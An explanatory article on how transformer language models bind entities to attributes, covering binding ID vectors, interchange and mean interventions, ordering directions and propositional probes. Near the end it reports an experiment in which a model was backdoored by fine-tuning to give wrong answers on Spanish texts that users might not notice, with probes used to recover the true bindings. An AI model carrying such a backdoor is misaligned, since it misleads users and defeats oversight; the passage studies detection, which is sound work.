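# How language models track which attribute belongs to which entity and which value belongs to which variable

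## The binding problem and how researchers study it inside a transformer

In language models, binding means representing which attribute belongs to which entity, or which value belongs to which variable, in a text. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which turn each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and revise those vectors layer by layer. If a model reads about a green square and a blue circle and is then asked the circle's colour, it should answer "blue", even though both colours appear in the text and nothing in its earlier training favours blue circles over green ones.

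To track which attribute belongs to which object, a network must store more than the words in a phrase. "A green square and a blue circle" contains exactly the same words as "a blue square and a green circle". If a network represented each phrase by adding up one vector per word, the two phrases would get the same vector, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and no later step could recover which colour went with which shape. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. The problem arises when there is a second object of the same kind. If there were only a green square, the network could store "green" and "square" without linking them.

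Binding also differs from recalling facts learned in training. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and ask which city Bob lives in. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and this fact is stored in its weights, the numbers that stay the same for every text. The link between Bob and Thailand holds only in this text. Swapping the two names changes the correct answer but not the weights, so the link must be in the activations, the numbers that the network computes for each input.

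### An older dispute

For decades, researchers questioned whether neural networks could bind at all. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) discusses the "superposition catastrophe", von der Malsburg's 1986 name for the difficulty of keeping several objects separate in one set of units. The paper attributes networks' weakness at binding to how they route information. In an ordinary network, the architecture and weights largely determine which information flows where, and both are fixed after training.

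The best-known attack came earlier, from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. In a classical symbol system, the expression "A&B" literally contains "A", and one rule covers every expression of the form "P&Q". They argued that a network node labeled "A&B" has no parts, even though its label does, and merely excites a node labeled "A". *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* also appeals to systematicity: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, as one would expect if thoughts have recombinable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn did consider one role for networks, as the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

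Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, replied with a construction. Give every role in a structure a vector r and every filler of a role a vector f. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an element of f with an element of r, and the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Colours can serve as fillers and shapes as roles, with green = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). A green square and a blue circle then give the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while a blue square and a green circle use the same colours and shapes but give the table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying either table by the vector for "circle" returns the circle's colour. This readout is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, and it degrades gradually when a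 structure becomes too large for the space.

A construction shows that binding in vectors is possible, but not that trained networks do it. The same limit applies to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), which describes a modified transformer programmed by hand to fill in templates made of meaningless symbols. McCoy and colleagues studied trained models. They fitted sums of tensor products to the internal vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and then edited individual role–filler pairs. Across 31 kinds of edit, in arithmetic, logic, code and English sentences, the model behaved as the edit predicted 90.3% of the time on average. They take the shortfall as a sign that networks only approximate symbol systems. However, the good fit doesn't favor the tensor product over the major rival schemes,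 because the formula they fitted includes all of them as special cases. They also make no claim about how the network builds such vectors.

### What a transformer does with a text

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, while another kind of component works on each position separately.

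A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at each position that might supply it. It compares the query at position i with the key at position j, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted values to the stream at i:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), output(i) = Σ weight(i, j) vⱼ

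Here d is the length of the query, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. A final linear map, left out here, brings the output back to the size of the stream. The parameters that produce queries and keys stay fixed after training, but the queries and keys depend on the text, so the routing does too. This partly answers the complaint about fixed routes. A head at the end of the question about the circle can fetch "blue" if its query matches the key at "blue" better than the key at "green". For that to happen, something in the stream at "blue" has to mark it as the circle's colour. One candidate is a binding ID, an abstract tag that an entity and its attribute share.

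The condition j ≤ i in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "Alice lives in the capital city of France", the vector at "Alice" therefore cannot contain anything about France. The model must link the two at "France" or later, or rely on codes that it computes separately at each token, such as "first person" and "first country". In "green square", the colour comes first, so the vector at "square" can take it in directly. A question at the end cannot affect the vectors of the text before it, so those vectors have to serve any question that might follow.

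GPT-OSS, like all the models in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which adds no position vector to the residual stream. So if the residual stream of such a model contains a code for "first" or "second", the model has computed it.

### Four tools and one worked case

Suppose that a researcher suspects the residual stream at "France" of carrying a mark that ties it to Alice.

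The easiest test is a probe. The researcher collects the vectors at the country tokens from many texts of this form and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict whether each country belongs to the first person or the second. High accuracy on new texts shows that the vectors contain this information in a form a simple classifier can read, but not that the model uses it. Here the classifier may also have learned only the order of the countries, since the first country always belongs to the first person. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a simple classifier misses.

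A probe's overall accuracy can be very misleading, as *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) shows by reanalysing an experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021). The experiment used texts that described seven beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions to pour, mix and drain them. A probe on the models' activations recovered the correct state of 75–76% of the entities, but most of the states were easy to predict. Of all the states, 62.7% were the same as the initial ones, and in another 24.9% the beaker had ended up empty, which a single instruction to drain it can reveal. The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases but only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%, where the state depended on combining the initial description with later changes.

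An interchange intervention tests use directly, by replacing an activation and watching the answer. Feng and Steinhardt describe it in four steps:

1. Run the model on the target text, about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and keep all activations.
2. Run it on a source text with other names and countries, say Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan.
3. Replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", and hold everything else in the target text as it was.
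4. Ask the questions again and compare the answers.

If the model still answers that Alice lives in Paris, the activations at "France" play no part in the answer, unless the same information is also stored elsewhere. Feng and Steinhardt, for example, found that the token right after a name also carries the name's binding information, so they patched both tokens. If the model now places Alice in Rome and Bob still in Bangkok, the activations at "France" carry both the country and whatever connects it to Alice. Because the other activations stay frozen, the test shows what a token stores but not how the model came to store it there. It also doesn't show which part of the transplanted vector changed the answer.

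Path patching narrows the replacement to a single connection. Say that one late head copies the country into the answer, and that an earlier head may be telling it where to look. ("Telling" here means only that the earlier head's output enters the later head's query.) The researcher replaces the earlier head's output solely where it feeds that query and leaves its other effects alone. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, use the method to trace whole circuits, meaning sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They record the log probability of the correct word on the original input, patch in each head's activation from an altered input, and score the head by the relative change:

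S = (log p_patched − log p_original) / log p_original

After finding the highest-scoring heads, researchers look for the heads that feed into them, working backward from the answer into the text. The result is a map of which heads feed which. It does not show what information passes between them, and it includes only heads that handle something that differs between the two inputs. Tang and colleagues also point out that whether two circuits share heads does not establish whether they work alike.

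A mean intervention changes one property of an activation and keeps the rest. Over 500 samples, Feng and Steinhardt average the difference between the activations at the second country and those at the first. Because the countries vary at random, their identities cancel out, leaving a vector Δ for whatever systematically separates second from first. They then add Δ to the activations at "France" and subtract it from those at "Thailand". If Δ carries the binding information, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although each country token still represents its own country. As a control, they repeat the procedure with vectors of the same length in random directions to check whether any change of that size would scramble the answers. The method assumes that the model represents the property by adding a vector. If the model encodes it another way, a mean intervention may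 fail even though the binding is there. A successful swap also requires further tests to determine what Δ encodes, because Δ includes everything that systematically differs between the first and second positions.

### The two standard tasks

Most experiments on binding use lists of entities and attributes like the one about Alice and Bob. Feng and Steinhardt build 100 such texts from random names and countries and query every entity in each, so a model that ignores the binding scores about 1/n on texts with n pairs. Their model gives higher probability to attributes in later positions, whoever they belong to, so they subtract each attribute's median log probability before choosing the highest-scoring one. Variants use coloured shapes, attributes several tokens long, or texts that list all the entities before any attribute, so that the model can't rely on adjacency. Programs pose the same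 problem, with variables in place of entities and values in place of attributes.

The other standard task, Kim and Schuster's boxes task, adds changes over time. It measures entity tracking, meaning how accurately a model reports the current state of entities after events have altered it. A text first describes seven boxes, each with up to three objects from a pool of 100 common nouns. It then lists operations that put an object in a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. In an example from Tang and colleagues, Box 1 starts with a peach, a watch goes into it, a jar leaves Box 2, and an apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1, so the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. The original dataset has 2,200 scenarios of 12 operations each. Each scenario has a question about every box at the start and after every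 operation, for a total of 7 × 13 = 91 questions.

Several design rules prevent models from using shortcuts. A brain is as likely to be in Box 4 as in any other box, so knowing where objects usually appear in ordinary text doesn't help. No operation explicitly empties a box, because that sentence alone would reveal the answer, as "drain" did with the beakers. An answer counts only if it names every object in the box and no others, in any order. Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box in question rather than as one overall figure, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) does the same. They separate the results this way because a model can answer correctly about an unaffected box by copying from the opening description, and such boxes are common because each operation affects at most two of the seven.

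Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, object that the boxes format resembles executing a program more than reading. They wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and gave them to models and 48 human participants. People got 75.3% right when they had to recall an object's location and 79.3% when they had to choose between two locations. In the choice format, a model with 410 million parameters reached the human level, whereas Kim and Schuster had found that GPT-3, with 175 billion, mostly repeated the initial state of the boxes. More natural prose cannot account for the whole gap, because choosing the likelier of two places for one object is easier than listing everything in a box. Failure on the boxes task is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot bind.

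Studies of mechanisms have mostly avoided this difficulty by leaving out the operations. Without them, a text about boxes has the same structure as an entity–attribute list, with boxes in place of people and objects in place of countries.

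## Binding ID vectors: a shared tag added to entity and attribute

For lists of this kind, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a language model gives each pair its own tag, or binding ID. For a text with n pairs, numbered from 0, their hypothesis has four steps:

1. For pair k, the model forms a binding ID that does not depend on which entity and attribute make up the pair. In texts with a set number of pairs, the integer k can stand for this ID.
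2. It stores both the entity and the ID k in the activations at the entity's token.
3. It stores both the attribute and the ID k in the activations at the attribute's token.
4. To answer a question about an entity, it retrieves the attribute that has the same ID.

The hypothesis is also that nothing else in these activations affects the answer. If so, two functions describe everything relevant to the answer. Γ_E(e, k) gives the activations for entity e with ID k, and Γ_A(a, k) gives those for attribute a with ID k. "Activations" here means a token's residual stream at every layer. The experiments change all the layers at once, so they cannot show which layer writes the tag.

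A model could solve the task in at least two other ways. It could store the name "Alice" itself at "France", which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Or it could store no link and rely on position, finding "Alice" in the text and taking the next country. Feng and Steinhardt derived two predictions from their hypothesis, factorizability and position independence, and each conflicts with one of these alternatives.

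### Factorizability and position independence

Factorizability means that replacing the activations at one item changes that item and nothing else. Feng and Steinhardt tested it in LLaMA-30B, Meta's 2023 open model, on the capitals task with two pairs. In the target text, Alice is again in France and Bob in Thailand, and in the source text, Carol is in Italy and Dan in Japan. France and Italy each belong to pair 0 of their text. If the hypothesis is right, the activations at "Italy" hold the country and the tag 0, so when they replace the activations at "France", Alice's tag, which is also 0, should lead to Italy. Under direct binding, the transplanted activations would hold the name "Carol", and a search for Alice's country would find nothing.

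The results fit the hypothesis. After Feng and Steinhardt replaced the first person's country, the model gave high probability to the new country's capital when asked about that person, and its answers about the second person did not change. When they replaced Alice's activations with Carol's, the model associated Carol with Alice's country. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model associated the new name with the new country. It gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates when asked about Alice, whose activations were now gone.

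Position independence means that the bindings survive when the items trade places. Rotary encoding makes this easy to test, because position enters only when a head compares a query with a key:

score(i, j) = (Rᵢ W_q xᵢ) · (Rⱼ W_k xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at positions i and j, the matrices W_q and W_k turn them into a query and a key, and Rᵢ and Rⱼ rotate the results by angles that depend on the position. Replacing Rⱼ with the rotation for another position makes attention work as if xⱼ were at that position, without changing xⱼ itself. Feng and Steinhardt used this to shift the apparent positions of the two names step by step until they had swapped, and then did the same with the two countries.

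Exchanging the positions did not reverse the model's answers, so the model was not looking for the next country after a name. Moving the names barely changed the probabilities. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to the model's general preference for later attributes, a bias that is separate from binding. Rotary encoding may cause this bias, because it tends to weaken attention to distant tokens. Subtracting the medians corrects for the bias, and assigning all the countries the same position limits it. Neither correction uses the right answers, so if the corrected model answers correctly, the activations must contain the binding.

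Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that the two properties together come close to implying the whole mechanism. Factorizability lets a researcher take an entity's activations from any text where it belonged to pair k and use them as Γ_E(e, k), and likewise for attributes. The researcher can then fill a text with any combination of items and IDs. Position independence means that their arrangement makes no difference, so the answer depends only on which entity and attribute share an ID.

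But position independence doesn't rule out a tag that encodes order. The intervention changes a token's apparent position but leaves its residual stream vector intact, including any code for "first" or "second" stored there. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the tag is such a code, and point out that in a list with one attribute per entity, a pair's binding ID and its order are interchangeable.

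### Adding and subtracting tags

Factorizability leaves open how a token's activations combine the item with its tag. The simplest possibility is a sum:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The vectors f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the entity and the attribute, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) represent the tag they share. A binding ID is the pair b_E(k) and b_A(k), one vector for entities and one for attributes. The two vectors need not be similar, as long as the model can match them by their shared k.

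In this scheme, each token keeps its own sum. "France" plus tag 0 and "Thailand" plus tag 1 are two separate vectors, and a later token can attend to one without the other. The model would lose track of which country had which tag only if it added those two vectors together, just as adding up one vector per word loses track of which colour goes with which shape.

To test additivity, Feng and Steinhardt needed to move tags around without touching the items. No experiment can isolate b_A(k) itself, because adding some constant vector to every tag and subtracting it from every item would leave all the activations the same. Differences between tags don't have this problem:

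Δ_A(k) = b_A(k) − b_A(0) = Γ_A(a, k) − Γ_A(a, 0)

Taken literally, the formula calls for the same country in both places. Averaging over random countries, as in the mean intervention described earlier, makes this unnecessary:

Δ_A(k) ≈ average of [Z_A(k) in one text − Z_A(0) in another]

Z_A(k) stands for the measured activations at the k-th attribute. Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ_E(k) for entities in the same way.

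Now take Alice in France (pair 0) and Bob in Thailand (pair 1), and swap the tags of the two countries:

at "France": f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

at "Thailand": f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) − Δ_A(1) = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

Alice still has b_E(0), which now matches Thailand's tag, so the two people's answers should switch. Swapping the names' tags instead, with Δ_E(1), should have the same effect. After both swaps, Alice and France both have tag 1, so the model should give the original answers again.

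The table gives the accuracy on the original text, so a complete reversal would score 0. The last two columns give the results for the random control vectors.

| Intervention | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Swap the attributes' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Swap the entities' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
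| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Scores near 0 mean the model consistently chose the other person's country. If the swaps had only damaged its information about who lived where, it would have guessed between the two countries and scored about 0.5. The last row is even harder to explain as damage, because two harmful edits would not normally undo each other's effects. The random vectors show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

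*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) reports measurements relevant to additivity in newer models. The average entity activation at each list position accounts for 98.1–99.9% of the variance in seven of eight models, and for 23% in the eighth, OLMo-2. The remainder, which distinguishes one entity from another, is nearly orthogonal to the position-dependent part, so editing one can leave the other almost unchanged, as the additive formula requires. However, these percentages don't measure the tag itself, because the position-dependent part may include much that is unrelated to binding.

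Swapping the tags also changes the model's answers when the task requires more reasoning. Answering "Paris" already takes one step beyond the text, which mentions only France. Feng and Steinhardt added another step in a task for the larger LLaMA-65B. Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland; the person living in Paris likes tan, and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust. The model has to name Elizabeth's favourite colour. Without an intervention, it was right 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Swapping one set of tags reduced this to 24–28%, and swapping both restored it to 71% and 77%. If the scoring compared only the two people's colours, as the main task's scoring compared only two countries, a perfect reversal would make only the original errors count as correct, giving 27% and 21%, which is close to the observed figures.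 The swap therefore seems to have changed where the model placed each person, while its ability to reason from there stayed about the same.

### Nearby tags and distant tags

The texts in these experiments supply only two or three tags. Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether a model can use tags that no pair in the text has. They ran this test on LLaMA-13B, which needed less computing power.

They first estimated Δ(1) and Δ(2), for entities and attributes alike, from texts with three pairs. In a text with two pairs, they then subtracted Δ(1) from the second pair, so that both pairs had tag 0. As expected, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart, and its accuracy fell to chance. Finally they gave each pair a new tag by adding a mixture of the two difference vectors:

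v = η Δ(1) + ν Δ(2)

The numbers η and ν can take any value. With η = ν = 0.5, for example, the tag lies halfway between the tags of the second and third pairs. Feng and Steinhardt fixed the first pair's tag and varied the second pair's tag across a grid.

Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two tags were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. This held for tags between the three original ones and for tags beyond them, including some with negative values of η or ν. These results suggest that the tags lie in a continuous binding subspace, where the distance between two tags determines how well the model can tell their pairs apart.

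Attention naturally produces this pattern because two similar tags get similar scores, and softmax then divides the weight between them. A system that compared discrete labels would not, since it could not use a label halfway between two others. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some heads compare tags in this way, but they did not look for those heads. Their grid also covered only one plane, so it could not show how many dimensions the binding subspace has.

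### Other tasks, larger models and images

If tags are abstract, those from one task should work in another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts from the capitals task, each with three entity-attribute pairs, and then added difference vectors estimated from other tasks. Guessing among the three countries gives an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the difference vectors | What its texts look like | Accuracy on capitals |
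|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| Parallel | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| Fruits | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A name followed by a short biography | 0.47 |
| Nothing added | – | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.31 |

In the parallel task, each sentence contains all the names and all the countries, so a mark that meant "in the same sentence" could not link Alice to France. Yet the vectors from this task worked almost as well as the capitals task's own vectors. In the shapes task, the colours are the entities and the shapes are the attributes, so the entity is an adjective and comes last.

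The result for biographies is probably weak because the information about the attribute is spread over many tokens, not because the model uses different tags for them. A biography is usually a full sentence, and the model has to infer the person's occupation from it. When Feng and Steinhardt tested factorizability on this task, replacing a name worked, but replacing the first token of a biography did not. A difference vector that they estimated from biographies would then contain only part of the tag.

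Successful transfer doesn't show whether the vectors encode anything beyond order. In all of these tasks the first entity goes with the first attribute, the second with the second, and so on, so vectors that encoded only "first", "second" and "third" would transfer just as well.

The texts also all come from templates, and real prose rarely lists people and countries so neatly. Some evidence suggests that the tags are not confined to templates. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that use the binding subspace to link names with attributes. The probes were trained on templated English but also worked on short stories and their Spanish translations.

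To compare models of different sizes, Feng and Steinhardt rotated the tags among three pairs, giving the first entity the second one's tag, the second the third one's, and the third the first one's:

Z_E(k) → Z_E(k) + Δ_E(π(k)) − Δ_E(k), with π(0) = 1, π(1) = 2, π(2) = 0

If the tags control the answers, the model should now assign each person the next person's country, and the last person the first one's. Rotating the attributes' tags should shift the answers in the opposite direction. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on the capitals task in the LLaMA family and in Pythia, a series of open models ranging from very small to fairly large. The larger the model, the more reliably its answers followed the rotation, and every sufficiently large model showed the effect. They take this as a counterexample to the common intuition that larger models are harder to interpret. Part of the trend may arise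 simply because models too small to solve the task have no reliable bindings to rotate.

Small networks can also learn to use binding tags in some settings. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on two-pair sequences. Swapping the tags reversed 100% of the answers, even in a network without attention.

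Feng and Steinhardt also tested texts that link three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts." They kept one of the three the same within each text, asked about another and had the model supply the third. If everyone in a text is from Italy, for instance, the question might be what Carol from Italy likes. Across all six ways of assigning these roles to names, countries and hobbies, accuracy was 1.00 without an intervention, at most 0.03 after swapping one set of tags, and at least 0.99 after swapping both. These scores are slightly better than those on the capitals task, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to the model not having to work out a capital. However, because one item never varies within a text, the problem is not much harder than linking two things. A text with two Carols and two Italians would be a stricter test, because neither the name nor the country alone would be enough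 to find the hobby.

Tags can also link a picture to text. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes both images and text. They gave it a picture of a green sphere and a red cube, along with text stating that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I, and asked what the sphere contained. To answer, the model has to link the sphere in the picture to the words "green object", and those words to item P.

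Saravanan and colleagues estimated difference vectors for the image patches showing the objects, the colour words and the items. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to at most 0.05 when they swapped the tags of either the objects or the items, and returned to 1.00 for one object and 0.95 for the other when they swapped both. Random vectors had no effect. Swapping the tags of the colour words also had no effect, so by the time of the question the model no longer seemed to need the colours to get from an object to its item. Consistent with this, when they replaced the activations of the sphere with those of a cone from another picture, the model answered that the cone contained item P, even though the cone was not green.

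All the texts and pictures in these experiments contain few items, with two objects in the pictures and two or three pairs in the mean interventions on text. The results may not hold for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms*, which studies how models retrieve items from longer lists, finds that as the number of pairs grows, retrieval by an item's position becomes noisy and unreliable in the middle of the list, and models supplement it with other ways of finding the answer.

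### Direct binding in a multiple-choice task

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model does not use binding IDs. In this multiple-choice task, the text lists the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then gives a film review, and the model has to classify the review by giving the right letter. Since the options come first, the model has to link each letter to its word before it reads the review.

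For the source text, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the letters, so that A meant "Negative" and C meant "Positive", but kept the words in the same order. Under the binding ID hypothesis, the activations at "Negative" should be equivalent in the two texts because they hold the same word and the same tag. Copying them from one text to the other should change nothing.

Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from the source text, starting with the last token of each option line and gradually including earlier ones. Copying those at "ative", the last piece of the word, and at the whitespace after it was enough to make the model use the source text's letters nearly every time. Both tokens are the same in the two texts, so the difference must come from what the model has stored there, which is probably the letter itself. This is called direct binding, because the word's activations contain its label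 and the model needs no tag to connect them.

It is not clear why the model stores the letter directly here, but the multiple-choice format is a more likely cause than the model's fine-tuning. Feng and Steinhardt switched to Tulu-13B, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30B could not solve the task with the options in front. The fine-tuning could have led to direct binding, but Feng and colleagues later found a binding subspace for names, countries, jobs and foods in Tulu-2-13B, another instruction-tuned model of the same size. Word order alone cannot explain direct binding either. The letter comes before the word, so the word's activations can take it in, but the name also comes before the country in "Alice lives in the capital city of France", where the model relies on tags.

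## What the tag encodes: order, relation and the shape of the binding subspace

Dai and colleagues tested whether the tag encodes order by searching the activations for an ordering ID, their name for a code that marks an item as first, second and so on. Each text lists seven object-box pairs, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ends with a question such as "Box Z contains the". They ran Llama-2-7B on 1,000 of these texts and collected its activations at the box's letter in the question.

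They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method receives no labels indicating which box came first. In the middle layers, the letters still lined up along the main direction in the order their boxes were listed. In other layers, letters from different list positions were mixed together.

To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues took the letter of the first box and pushed its activation along the direction in steps:

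x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the activation at layer 8, B projects it onto the two leading directions, v is the length of a step, β is the number of steps and α sets the strength. In one text the boxes held coffee, stone, a map, a coat, string, a watch and meat, in that order. With no intervention, the model should answer that Box Z contains the coffee. One step changed the answer to "stone" and two steps changed it to "map". Four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat", which are that many places after "coffee" in the list. The only miss was at three steps, which gave "map" again instead of "coat". Dai and colleagues explain such misses by noting that each rank occupies a stretch of the line, so a step of fixed length sometimes stays within one stretch or jumps over the next.

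The same pattern held on average in six sets of texts, whose relations included selling and pushing as well as containing. Each item's score peaked when the number of steps roughly matched its rank. Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B also have such a direction.

### Position in the text and rank among like items

This result is compatible with position independence, the finding that bindings survive when the items trade places, because position and rank are different. A token's position is the number of tokens before it, while an item's rank is its place among items of the same kind. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of a text shifts every later token by several positions but doesn't change which box comes first. Feng and Steinhardt's test changed only the items' apparent positions, so it left any code for rank unchanged.

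Dai and colleagues checked that their direction follows rank rather than token position. When they put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list, the value along the direction correlated strongly with rank and hardly at all with filler length. When they repeated one of the sentences, so that boxes of different rank stood at the same token position, the activations still lined up by rank. They also inserted a run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. One step along the direction still led to the second object, though it should have led to an "ah" if the step changed the position that the model looked for.

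Rank alone doesn't establish that two things belong together. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that they mentioned the apple and Box E near each other without placing one in the other. The apple's value along the direction still correlated strongly with the box's, only slightly less than before. The code therefore seems to reflect that both came first, whether or not the text relates them. The experiments also cover only tokens in the question, so they show which rank the model looks for but not how it marks the items when it first reads the list.

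### Finding the subspace from second derivatives

Feng and colleagues searched for the binding subspace without assuming that it encodes order. They looked for directions that affect the answer only when an entity and an attribute change together. Their method, applied to Tulu-2-13B, has four steps:

1. Give the model a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore. Therefore, John lives in".
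2. Erase the binding by moving the two names' tags to their midpoint, and the two countries' tags to theirs.
3. Perturb the names' activations by a vector x and the countries' activations by a vector y. Let F(x, y) be the probability of the right country, averaged over both people and 20 texts.
4. Compute the matrix of mixed second derivatives, H, with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²F / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ.

The mixed derivative suits the problem because a tag on a name is useless without a matching tag on a country. After the erasure, changing x alone gives the model nothing to match, and the same goes for y. F should rise only when both change in directions that the model treats as a match, and H measures this joint effect. Feng and colleagues then split H into pairs of directions, one for names and one for countries, ranked by the size of their effect:

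H = U S Vᵀ

The first few columns of U span the binding subspace for names, and those of V the one for countries.

In texts about three people, Feng and colleagues exchanged two people's activations only within a 50-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. For all three pairs, the two people's answers switched and the third person's stayed the same, even though the subspace had been found using only texts about two people. For comparison, they used gradient descent to train a subspace to make the swap succeed in two-person texts, but it failed to swap the second and third person. Random subspaces of every size also failed.

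The method gives a similarity score for any two tokens s and t, computed from their activations at layer 15:

d(s, t) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ

With two people, the score was high for tokens about the same person, even when one sentence listed both names and then both countries. With three, it did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 dimensions are unrelated to binding, which would add noise to the score without affecting the swaps.

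### Reading out propositions when the answers are wrong

Feng and colleagues used the similarity score to build propositional probes, which turn activations into statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). Simple classifiers first check every token for a name, a country, an occupation or a food. The probe then assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with which it has the highest similarity score. This design needs only examples of the individual words, whereas a classifier for whole statements would need examples of every combination.

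Each text describes two people with three attributes each, so a perfect readout has six propositions. The table compares the probes with the model's own answers to questions about the same texts. "All correct" is the share of texts with exactly the right set of propositions. "Overlap" is the number of correct propositions divided by the number that appear in the readout, the correct set or both, so a readout with one wrong country and the other five propositions right scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

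| Texts | Probes: all correct | Probes: overlap | Answers: all correct | Answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Stories in Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
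| Stories in Spanish, backdoored model | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In ordinary use, the model's answers are at least as good as the probes'. The probes become useful when something corrupts the model's answers. In the middle rows, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite," which could have altered the activations of everything after it, but the probes' scores hardly changed. This is perhaps the easier case for the probes, since a model has to represent the right answer in some form to give the opposite one.

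The backdoor is a harder case for the probes. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, which an English-speaking user might not notice. The model then never answered correctly about these texts, but the probes still recovered most of the propositions. They got the whole set right in only 9% of texts, down from 26%, so the fine-tuning damaged either the representations or the probes' ability to decode them.

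Feng and colleagues also tested gender bias. Their texts gave two people's occupations and countries, then stated the gender of the person living in each country. To find a nurse's gender, for instance, the model had to use the nurse's country. Both the answers and the similarity score were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the score was much less biased. Bias therefore seems to enter both when the model binds the gender to the occupation and when it answers.

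Feng and colleagues also tested the probes on texts in which rank gives the wrong binding. For example, a text might introduce two friends, then give the country where "the latter" lives before the country where "the former" lives, so that the first country belongs to the second person. If the subspace encoded rank alone, the probes would get every such text wrong. They got 44% right, compared with 25% for assigning each country at random, and in 78% of the failures they assigned both countries to the same person. When Feng and colleagues required each person to have one country, accuracy rose to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The subspace thus contains both rank and the binding stated in the text.

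The bias toward rank may come from the model itself. Given "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", the model tended to name Alice as both the first and the second person in the text. It also answered very poorly, while the probes did about as well as before.

### A grid of entities and relations

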